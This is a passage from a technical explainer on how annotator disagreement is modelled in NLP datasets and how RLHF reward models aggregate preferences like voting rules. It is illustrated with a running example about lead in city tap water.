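Shares can also mislead when several labels are correct at once. In *ViClaim* (Giedemann, von Däniken and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked each sentence from 1,798 short videos as a factual claim worth checking, a factual claim not worth checking, an opinion, or none of these, and could choose more than one. Most of the ambiguity arose because several labels fitted and annotators had picked different ones. For example, a sentence accusing politicians of lying and of getting rich at ordinary people's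 expense is both an opinion and a factual claim worth checking. If half the annotators chose only "opinion" and half chose only "worth checking", a soft label that must add up to 100% would give each 50%, as if it were uncertain which one applied. A separate yes-or-no target for each label lets both be true, but only if annotators mark every label that fits.

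## Modelling each annotator instead of one truth

A soft label records how many annotators accepted a claim but not which ones. In the tap-water case, the target for R would be one third no matter which of the three annotators had accepted it. A developer who records who gave each answer can train a model to predict each annotator's answers separately. Given enough examples, the model could learn that Annotator 2 tends to doubt whether a rule applies and that Annotator 3 tends to doubt measurements.

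### The case for keeping every label

Xu and Jurgens trace early criticism of the single correct label to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced annotations reflect a single truth. In 2021, Basile and colleagues argued that researchers should account for disagreement when evaluating models. Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" in 2022. In 2023, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile set out perspectivism as a general position and called for models that integrate different viewpoints.

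Perspectivism has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, dataset builders keep and publish every annotator's labels, but later users can merge them. The stronger form also keeps the labels separate during training and evaluation, so a model succeeds by reproducing each annotator's answers, including minority answers.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) adds a practical argument that majority voting can produce inconsistent labels even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase, and a different group judges each one. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second group don't, the posts get opposite labels, and the difference is noise to a model trained on those labels. The same can happen with factual claims if the two groups read "broke the limit" differently.

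### How a model predicts individual annotators

**One prediction head per annotator.** Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues start with BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Every annotator has a small output layer of their own, called a head, which converts those numbers into the probability that this person would choose each label. All the heads share the same underlying language model. The loss for an item is the sum of the losses for the people who judged it, so an annotator who skipped the item has no effect. For R, with p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the three heads' probabilities for "true", the loss is

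−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂) − log(1 − p₃).

The loss is smallest when p₁ is 1 and the other two outputs are 0. The average of the three outputs is then one third, the same as the soft label, but the separate outputs also show which annotator accepted the claim.

One of their datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 social media posts and 18 annotators, with about three labels per post, so each head learns from about 4,800 posts on average. In other datasets, a head can have much less training data. In GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, some annotators contributed as few as three labels.

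**Annotator embeddings.** Each annotator has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. A single shared network combines it with the numbers that represent the text to predict that person's label. Annotators who answer alike can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's answers to help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens consider this design better suited than separate heads to datasets with thousands of annotators and few labels from each.

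A large language model can also predict an annotator's label from examples of their earlier labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in learning from disagreement. The winning system, Opt-ICL, included as many of the annotator's earlier labels in its prompt as possible. Its developers found that these examples greatly improved the predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference.

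**Clusters.** *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of modelling every annotator by grouping those who tend to agree. It calculates κ for every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, converts it into a distance of 1 − κ, and groups the annotators with a standard clustering algorithm. The model then predicts one label per group. For a dataset in Nigerian Pidgin, the method sorted eleven annotators into groups of three, three and five.

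### One answer still requires an aggregation rule

Modelling each annotator postpones the discursive dilemma, because the model still has to combine the predicted votes into one answer when a user asks whether the city broke the lead limit. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues combine them by taking the majority of all the heads. If the three heads in the tap-water case reproduce their annotators perfectly, this method labels P and Q true and R false.

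Aggregating after prediction lets a developer apply majority voting, competence weights and the premise-based procedure to the same predicted votes, see where the results differ, and change the rule without collecting new labels. A system can also decline to answer when the heads disagree. In the tests by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, disagreement among heads tracked disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did.

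Per-annotator models can also fill in missing votes. If different people judged P, Q and R, a model can predict how each of them would have judged all three claims. But each head predicts one claim at a time, so its answers may not be consistent with each other. Suppose a head gives probabilities of 60% for P, 60% for Q and 40% for R. Rounding these to yes or no accepts P and Q but rejects R, which the real annotator would never do.

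Predicted votes do not add new evidence. If annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority of three. But if three people check a claim and a model predicts the votes of eight others, the group does not become as reliable as eleven fact-checkers, because those eight have not looked at the evidence. The predictions reflect their habits and anything the model already knows.

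Taking a majority vote among groups of annotators can reverse the overall majority, because it gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose all eleven Nigerian Pidgin annotators judge one item. Two people in each of the two three-person groups choose "positive", and everyone else chooses "negative". "Positive" wins two of the three groups, although only four of the eleven annotators chose it.

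**Jury learning**, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires the developer to choose explicitly whose votes count. According to Xu and Jurgens, the model predicts each annotator's vote from information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and its members' predicted votes determine the answer.

Suppose the model predicts that 70% of residents and 30% of water engineers would accept R. A jury of nine residents and three engineers would cast 7.2 of its 12 votes for R on average, and a jury with those numbers reversed would cast 4.8. The usual verdict changes with the jury, although the lead level is the same. When a jury judges whether a comment is insulting, a developer might reasonably want the people targeted by the comment to be well represented. For a factual claim, the relevant reason to choose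 a juror is competence, so jury selection becomes a crude form of competence weighting that gives each person a weight of one or zero.

Majority voting also involves a choice about whose judgment counts, but that choice is easier to overlook because everyone who happened to label the item gets one vote. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness studies in this field report gaps between groups without specifying what a fair result would be. They also warn that models with little data on a group may rely on stereotypes and so misrepresent the minority views they are meant to preserve.

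### How accurate the predictions are

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the 2025 competition. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label. The table shows error rates on the second task. For irony and inference, the error rate is the share of yes-or-no answers the system got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale's width.

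| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Always guessing the most frequent label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 18,778 | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 500 | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

On the irony dataset, only the winning system did significantly better than the simple guess. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard, but the sarcasm dataset has even more annotators and fewer labels per annotator (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), and the improvement there was larger. On the two small datasets, the three leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which most annotation projects don't collect. In every dataset, the same annotators appeared in the training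 and test data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict the judgments of new annotators.

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's labels and then calculated the distribution from those predictions. This suggests that modelling individuals can help even a developer who only wants soft labels. However, on the inference dataset, a system that used no information about annotators tied for first in predicting the distribution. It used a language model to generate 128 explanations per item and estimated ambiguity from how much the explanations conflicted.

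Annotators who often disagree with others are harder to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and emotion. For each annotator, it measured how often others gave a different answer to the same text. When this disagreement rate was one standard deviation higher, the algorithms' normalised squared error was 0.025 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For yes-or-no labels and predictions, that is 2.5 more mistakes per hundred predictions.

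Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards people with popular opinions. But unpredictable mistakes would have the same effect, and the study doesn't separate them from consistent disagreement. If an annotator chooses the wrong answer at random on 30% of yes-or-no items, no model can be expected to predict more than 70% of their answers. If they disagree equally often because they read the instructions in a consistent way, a model could in principle predict all of their answers.

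It found no significant link between the number of labels a person had contributed and the error in predicting that person's labels. One possible reason is partial pooling, in which a model treats annotators as different but related and relies on what is typical when there is little data on someone. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and found that the most successful methods do this. In the study by Lowmanstone and colleagues, though, the simplest baseline beat every other algorithm on some datasets. It predicts the average of the other annotators' ratings for the same text, without modelling individuals.

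Per-annotator training can also help predict the majority. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report that it did as well as or better than training on majority labels in seven yes-or-no tasks. Belay and colleagues tested sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 40 datasets and 18 languages, and report that training on clusters of annotators did significantly better than either majority labels or separate models for each annotator. Both groups scored the final answers against majority votes, so their results support keeping separate labels as a training technique but do not show that the final answers represent minorities better.

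### When disagreement is about facts

Almost all these tests concern taste, tone or offence. The inference task is the closest to fact-checking, but its annotators judge whether one sentence supports another, not whether either is true. An obvious objection to using perspectivism for factual claims is that it can preserve an annotator's mistake as if it were a legitimate difference in perspective.

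*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who each judge the true claim "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" on two occasions. One labels it true both times, while the other, who has less medical knowledge, labels it false both times. A per-annotator model could predict both people's labels perfectly, but the label it predicted for the second annotator would still be wrong. Because the mistake is stable, repeating the question doesn't expose it, and the fact that a model can predict it isn't evidence that it is a valid perspective.

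Working conditions can also produce disagreement unrelated to perspective. Xu and Jurgens, citing Mathieu Valette's 2024 critique and other work, say that detailed labelling schemes may inflate disagreement because people become less consistent when they work under poor conditions. Tired or badly paid annotators may also choose whatever label is quickest. A model that preserves these differences would reproduce the effects of poor working conditions, and collecting more detailed labels could increase those effects. Valette's criticism also applies to the weaker form of perspectivism, because publishing every label doesn't reveal which ones people gave carefully.

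Perspectivists can reply that annotators of factual claims often answer different questions. They may read ambiguous wording differently or require different amounts of proof. If Annotator 2 rejects any claim the documents don't explicitly confirm, and Annotator 1 accepts whatever the documents make likely, modelling them separately captures two usable standards. The developer can then choose the stricter one for medical claims and the more lenient one for film trivia. Merging the labels would produce an intermediate standard that neither annotator holds.

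This reply supports modelling readings and standards, which don't always correspond to individual annotators. The same annotator may read "can" differently from one claim to the next. Xu and Jurgens found that most methods attribute disagreement mainly to annotators, and that few model the ambiguity of the text or the wording of the task. For factual claims, ambiguous text and task wording are the causes most likely to make several labels valid.

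### Separating mistakes from valid differences

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to find out how much disagreement consists of mistakes. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair they chose one or more labels (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither) and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and marked whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own explanation.

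According to the first sentence in one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". According to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. One chose "contradicts", explaining that the text said 5 or 6 cents and not $5, but rejected this explanation in the second round. Another chose "follows" and also changed their mind. Only "neither" remained after the second round, so a soft label based on the first round would have recorded two mistakes as differences in perspective.

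| Labels kept | Total over 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an original annotator still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the original labels were errors by the researchers' definition. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so removing admitted mistakes did not eliminate the disagreement. These proportions don't apply to ordinary data, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The rise in α is partly automatic, especially in the last row, where a label is kept only if other people accept it.

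The method catches slips that people recognise on a second look, but it misses stable misconceptions like the one about vitamin D, since someone who lacks the relevant knowledge will approve the same explanation twice. Other annotators' approval is not a reliable check either. In the newspaper example, two colleagues accepted the "contradicts" explanation that its author had rejected.

A label's popularity is a weak guide to whether it is an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them in an earlier study. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 expected from random selection. Discarding unpopular labels would therefore remove many valid ones. Using the explanations for the labels worked better. Ranking by the other annotators' approval of the explanations found 47 errors, and GPT-4, which was also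 given the explanations, found 46.

Collecting those reasons is slow. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair.

Chew and colleagues used the same data to ask whether a task has one shared truth or several individual ones. They modelled the chance that one annotator (the judge) would accept an explanation written by another (the writer), and estimated how much each source contributed to the variance. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between sentence pairs, 0.23 between pairings of writer and judge, and 0.02 between writers. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better.

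Chew and colleagues say that individual truths should make the variance between authors and between pairings much larger than the variance between items, but in these figures it is much smaller. The largest source of disagreement is that some judges were stricter than others, which may reflect different standards of proof or more careful reading by some people. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell which. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable patterns of disagreement can arise when experts agree with one another and novices do the same, so such patterns don't establish that several answers are valid.

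### Rewriting the claim until the evidence settles it

If disagreement comes from ambiguous wording, a developer can change the wording instead of modelling the disagreement. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) calls this claim disambiguation. A person or model rewrites a claim so that a given passage of evidence clearly supports it. For the claim "The king of Cambodia does have power", the passage says that the king had no political power but that his word carried much influence. The revised claim includes both points, so annotators no longer have to agree on what "power" means.

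The researchers took claims from the AmbiFC dataset by Glockner and colleagues, mostly those with the most divided votes. An annotator labelled each claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or unsubstantiated, then revised it. The next annotator received the revised version as if it were a new claim. The process stopped when someone labelled the current version "supported". If three revisions weren't enough, the final text became "It is not clear from the evidence whether", followed by the original claim. About half the claims needed only one edit. The dataset has 1,501 revisions, including 762 in a subset for ambiguous claims.

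Annotators also make mistakes when rewriting claims. In a screening question, the claim was "Gold is the highest an album can go", and the passage listed the Platinum, Multi-Platinum and Diamond awards in that order. The correct revision names Diamond, but 15% of the revisions named Platinum and 6% named Multi-Platinum. Those annotators had probably stopped reading once they found enough to reject the original claim. Another person checks each revision and may catch such mistakes, but a single "supported" verdict ends the process.

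Staliūnaitė and Vlachos then trained Flan-T5, a small language model with 250 million parameters, to write the revisions. The best version generated several candidates and chose the one most similar to the others, as a rough substitute for agreement among people. Crowd workers judged whether the revisions for 50 test items were good disambiguations.

| Source of the revision | All claims | Ambiguous subset |
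|---|---|---|
| Original claim, copied unchanged | 27% | 10% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), shown eight examples | 67% | 60% |
| Flan-T5, best version | 72% | 74% |
| Human annotators | 82% | 85% |

People did significantly better than every model, and every model did significantly better than copying, but the differences between the models were not significant. Nearly a fifth of the human-written reference revisions still did not satisfy the crowd workers. An automatic measure of similarity to those references ranked unchanged copies above all the models' revisions, because a good revision often differs from the original by only a few words. Using that measure as a training reward would encourage a model to leave ambiguous claims unchanged.

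A revision states what the evidence supports, and Staliūnaitė and Vlachos say it isn't meant to represent the speaker's intention. If an official said that the city "broke the limit" and meant the yearly average, the revision "one household's sample was above the limit" would be true, but it would replace a false accusation with a correct one. A revision that covers both readings avoids this: "One household's sample was above the limit, but the yearly average was not." Annotators could accept that sentence whichever reading they had started from.

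Rewriting doesn't help when the evidence itself conflicts, for instance when two laboratories report different lead levels for the same sample. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents CLUE, a method for such cases that generates explanations of where pieces of evidence agree or conflict. Human raters found these explanations more helpful than explanations from a prompt that did not point to specific passages.

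## Learning truthfulness from preferences between answers

Developers can also train a model on people's preferences between answers, without asking anyone whether a claim is true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and developers then train a language model to write answers that score well.

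Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy loss between these predictions and the annotator's choices.

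The last stage is reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the starting version of the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer with probability proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If β is large, a slightly higher score makes an answer much more likely.

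### One vote for accuracy, style and length

A choice between two answers resembles a vote under the conclusion-based procedure, because each annotator weighs accuracy, clarity and length privately and reports only the result. Suppose three people compare a plain answer with a neatly formatted one. Two of them think the plain answer is more accurate, but one of these two still prefers the formatted answer for its layout. The third person thinks the formatted answer is better in every way. The formatted answer wins two to one, although most of the group considers it less accurate, and the reward model is trained on the result without the reasons for it. Unlike in the tap-water case, where all the annotators agreed on how P and Q determine R, each person here also decides how much accuracy counts.

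*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Another language model scored each answer's accuracy. Accuracy influenced votes more than any other attribute, but length and formatting also mattered, and users differed widely in how much weight they gave accuracy. Some users who seemed to care little about accuracy may simply have disagreed with the scoring model about which answers were accurate.

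People's stated priorities are a poor guide to what their ratings reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines data from 1,396 people who first said how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers. Factuality averaged 89 out of 100 in stated importance. But the ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language as with the text features the researchers chose to represent the stated qualities. This doesn't prove that people ignored accuracy, since a simple text feature can't detect whether a statement is true. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people prefer answers that agree with them.

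Asking annotators about accuracy separately would only partly solve the problem, because style affects that judgment too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowd workers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors, especially when the answers sounded assertive. When a model wrote less assertively, the workers reported more factual errors, while experts found fewer.

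### How a vague answer gets the highest score

Even if annotators cared only about content, the scores could favour an answer that avoids the question. Suppose a user asks whether boiling tap water removes lead, and a model offers three answers:

- **T (true):** "No, boiling doesn't remove lead."
- **V (vague):** "Boiling makes water safer in many cases, but it depends on what is in it."
- **F (a familiar falsehood):** "Yes, boiling removes the lead."

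Fifty-one percent of the annotators rank the answers T, V, F. The other 49% believe that boiling works and rank them V, F, T. T beats each of the other answers by 51% to 49%, but V gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

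| Answer | Preferred to T | Preferred to V | Preferred to F | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| V | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| F | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets T's score to zero. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed one. The fitted scores predict that V beats T 67% of the time and F 82%, and the average is 74.5%, the same as in the votes. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts must put the answers in the same order. The individual predictions can still be badly wrong. The scores predict that 67% of people prefer V to T, but only 49% do.

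If the language model originally gave each answer equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give V 58% of the time, T 29% and F 13%. With β = 5, it gives V 97% of the time.

V wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and mention the classic criticism that it favours bland options over ones people either love or hate. A true answer will inevitably divide annotators when many of them believe the opposite. T would need the support of more than two thirds of the annotators to get the highest score here. The training discourages F, which has the lowest score, but it teaches the model to avoid the misconception instead of correcting it.

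*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example about colours, in which three of five people rank blue first but red gets the highest Borda count. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that trained reward models rated vague answers and jargon-filled ones higher than the alternatives more often than people did, though the Borda count may not be the cause.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a more favourable case. The scores rank answers by the average value people give them if individual judgments vary around that average in the same way for every answer and independently between answers. If annotators cared only about accuracy and were equally error-prone on all answers, the true answer would therefore come first. The lead example breaks this condition because a shared misconception makes 49% of annotators undervalue T and overvalue F.

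The Borda count can also reward dishonest votes. Here, the 51% who know the truth could make the true answer, T, win only by endorsing a falsehood. If they all claimed to prefer F to V, V's average would fall to 49% and F's would rise to 50%, so T would win with 51%. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider such tactics less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the result is a score rather than a single winner.

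Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, in order to detect conflicts between annotators or criteria. They tested it on a dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%. However, this method would also favour V over T, because 49% of annotators rank T last.

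### How the alternatives affect the result

Including F makes V score higher than T, although nobody ranks F first. If annotators compared only T and V, T would score higher. Extra wordings of F help V further, because every annotator prefers V to each of them. With k wordings of F, T needs the support of more than (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the annotators to outscore V, which is 75% for two wordings and 90% for eight. Language models readily produce many versions of the same answer, so a comparison could easily include several wordings of F.

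Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy they attribute to Procaccia and colleagues, which reweights the Bradley–Terry loss so that answers with many near-duplicates count for less. If eight wordings of F together count as much as T or V, the threshold for T returns to two thirds. The method needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and its guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as an answer changes. Factual answers can violate this assumption. "Boiling removes lead" and "boiling doesn't remove lead" have almost the same wording, but changing one to the other reverses many people's votes. A similarity measure based mainly on wording could therefore treat a truth and a falsehood as near-duplicates.

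Developers can also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this. It ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, which is the Copeland rule. T, the true answer, then comes first with two wins. Discarding the vote shares helps here, although majority labels made models overconfident about single claims.

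Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. Its target is a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other model's answers. In the lead example, that model would always answer T. But Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny change in support can completely reverse the output. If 51% of annotators ranked the answers V, F, T, the model would always answer V.

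There may also be no answer that beats all the others. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers T, V, F, a third V, F, T, and a third F, T, V. Then T beats V, V beats F and F beats T, each by two to one. A model trained with Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time, so it would tell one user in three that boiling removes lead. This split may be a reasonable compromise on a matter of taste, but this question has a correct answer.

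### Overturning a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have any score. Under that assumption, an answer that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that with this constraint, the answer everyone prefers can score lower.

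They study linear reward models, which describe each answer by a list of numbers and score it with a weighted sum. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. Every annotator in their model also ranks answers by a weighted sum, and the developer sees every annotator's full ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. For each loss, there is a set of answers and annotators where every annotator prefers one answer to another, but the trained model scores the other answer higher. The scores can also contradict a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair.

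The proof starts with three answers that divide the annotators and adds a near-copy of each. Everyone slightly prefers one of the near-copies to its original. The large, disputed differences determine almost all of the fitted weights, which rank that near-copy below its original. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say the theorem still holds with the correct one.

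Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the problem with a simpler case in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The version below adds numbers and invented feature names. One annotator, who values accuracy twice as much as detail, compares three answers. The squares of the reward model's two weights add up to 1, which fixes their overall size.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
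|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the fitted scores rank B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in detail. The loss falls most when the model predicts these two comparisons confidently, so training puts a weight of almost 1 on detail and only about 0.06 on accuracy. Ranking B and C correctly would reduce the loss very little.

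The limit on the weights is essential because, without it, they could grow until the model fitted every comparison made by a single annotator. With several annotators, disagreement also helps limit the weights, because larger weights make predictions more confident, and confident predictions increase the loss on pairs where annotators disagree. A reward model could therefore give too little weight to small differences in accuracy if most of its training pairs differ mainly in length or detail.

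### Repairs and their cost

A more flexible formula doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the score can still contradict a unanimous preference when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and limited weights. Their examples need more answers as the polynomial's degree or the network's size increases. So no fixed size avoids the problem on every dataset, but a large reward model might still handle a particular dataset correctly.

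They also prove that a linear reward model's scores agree with unanimous preferences if the differences between paired answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. The proof requires some further assumptions, and the scores can still contradict majority preferences. No real dataset is distributed this evenly, but the result suggests that developers could come closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons. In the example above, that would mean including more pairs that differ mainly in accuracy.

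Ge and colleagues instead change the aggregation rule. Their rule builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers only the answers that a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that majorities prefer over the most other answers. The result matches the majority's ranking when a linear model can express it. However, the rule needs to know which answer most annotators prefer in every pair, and annotation projects usually compare only a small fraction of pairs.

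Nasipuri and colleagues ask how much they must correct a linear model's scores to satisfy both requirements. Suppose length is the only feature and three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2. A linear model can put the longest or the shortest first, but never the middle one. Adding a correction of slightly more than 1 to the middle answer's score puts it first. Their method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible without creating a cycle. It makes no assumptions about the annotators or about how the developer chose the pairs. If the scores must differ by a fixed margin, the total correction grows with the square of the number of answers in the worst case.

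These corrections apply only to answers in the training data, so they don't help when the model writes a new one. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear model violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The comparison didn't measure whether the linear model scored true answers higher.

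Richer features can also make a reward model fit the votes worse. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's avoidable loss has two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell answers apart, and the other from votes that no set of scores can fit. In the three-way cycle above, fitting each two-to-one vote requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. More features reduce the first part of the loss but can expose more cycles. In experiments on simulated and real preferences, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A feature that separates true answers from false ones could still be worth having, even if it makes the model fit the votes worse.

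### Fairness to annotators and accuracy

Ge and colleagues justify their axioms on the grounds that people can legitimately disagree because they have different values. They contrast this with the standard way of fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which treats annotators as noisy observers of one truth. Dai and Fleisig likewise note that theorists designed such axioms for cases without an obvious correct answer. The question of whether boiling water removes lead has a correct answer, so a rule can treat every annotator fairly and still reward the wrong answer.

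In the lead example, majority consistency requires T to score higher than V only because 51% of annotators happen to know the chemistry. If two in a hundred annotators switched from T to V, it would require the opposite. A developer who wanted accuracy would weight annotators by competence rather than equally.

Proportional representation conflicts with accuracy even more directly. Kim and colleagues propose that a model should give each answer with a probability at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. This protects minorities on questions of taste or politics. But if 30% of annotators ranked F first, a fully proportional model would tell 30% of users that boiling removes lead.

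Respecting unanimous preferences is easier to defend on grounds of accuracy. If annotators are competent and judge independently, a reward model that reverses their unanimous choice will usually be wrong. But if they all make the same mistake, the axiom requires the reward model to copy it.

Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake. Two annotators may both rank the answers T, V, F, one because F could lead someone to drink contaminated water, the other despite seeing little difference between the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

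Dai and Fleisig suggest a different test, based on distortion, the social choice term for how much value a rule can lose because the votes don't reveal everything that matters. They propose modelling annotators' biases as extra weight on some features of the text. For truthfulness, a developer could treat accuracy as the value and the appeal of length or confidence as the bias, then measure how often a reward model prefers a false answer to a true one on questions with known answers. The developer would still have to decide how to grade V, which contains nothing false but doesn't tell the user whether boiling removes lead.

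## What each target teaches a model to say

Suppose a developer trains six models on the three annotators' answers about the city's tap water, each with a different training target, and every model learns its target perfectly. A user then asks each model whether the city broke the lead limit in 2024. The answers range from a flat yes to a flat no, although all six targets were built from the same nine judgments.

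The table marks an entry "deduced" if it follows from how the target works and "measured" if an experiment supports it. The rewarded answers are all deduced. For the latent-truth model, each annotator has a competence of 0.7, and each claim is equally likely to be true or false before any judgments are considered.

| Training target | Rewarded answer on R | Consistent across P, Q and R? | Calibrated? | Open about the disagreement? |
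|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim majority | "No" | No, because P and Q get "yes" (deduced) | No, overconfident (measured) | No (deduced) |
| Premise-based | "Yes" | Yes (deduced) | No, hard labels push towards certainty (deduced) | No (deduced) |
| Conclusion-based | "No" | Yes, but only because P and Q have no labels (deduced) | No, hard labels push towards certainty (deduced) | No (deduced) |
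| Latent-truth | "Probably not" (30%) | No, 70% for both P and Q requires at least 40% for R (deduced) | Only if the assumed error rates are right (deduced) | No, 30% could also come from evidence nobody disputes (deduced) |
| Vote share | "33%" | Yes, until someone rounds the figures to yes or no (deduced) | Close to the votes (measured), but not to the truth (deduced) | Partly, it gives the size of the split (deduced) but often misses dissent (measured) |
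| Per-annotator | "One says yes, two say no" | Within each annotator's answers (deduced) | Depends on how the developer combines the answers (deduced) | Yes (measured) |

None of the measurements used linked factual claims. The overconfidence result comes from Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's photographs, the vote-share results from Glockner and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, and the per-annotator result from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Preference training isn't in the table because its result depends on which answers people compare, and it can favour a vague answer, as the Borda count did with the question about boiling water.

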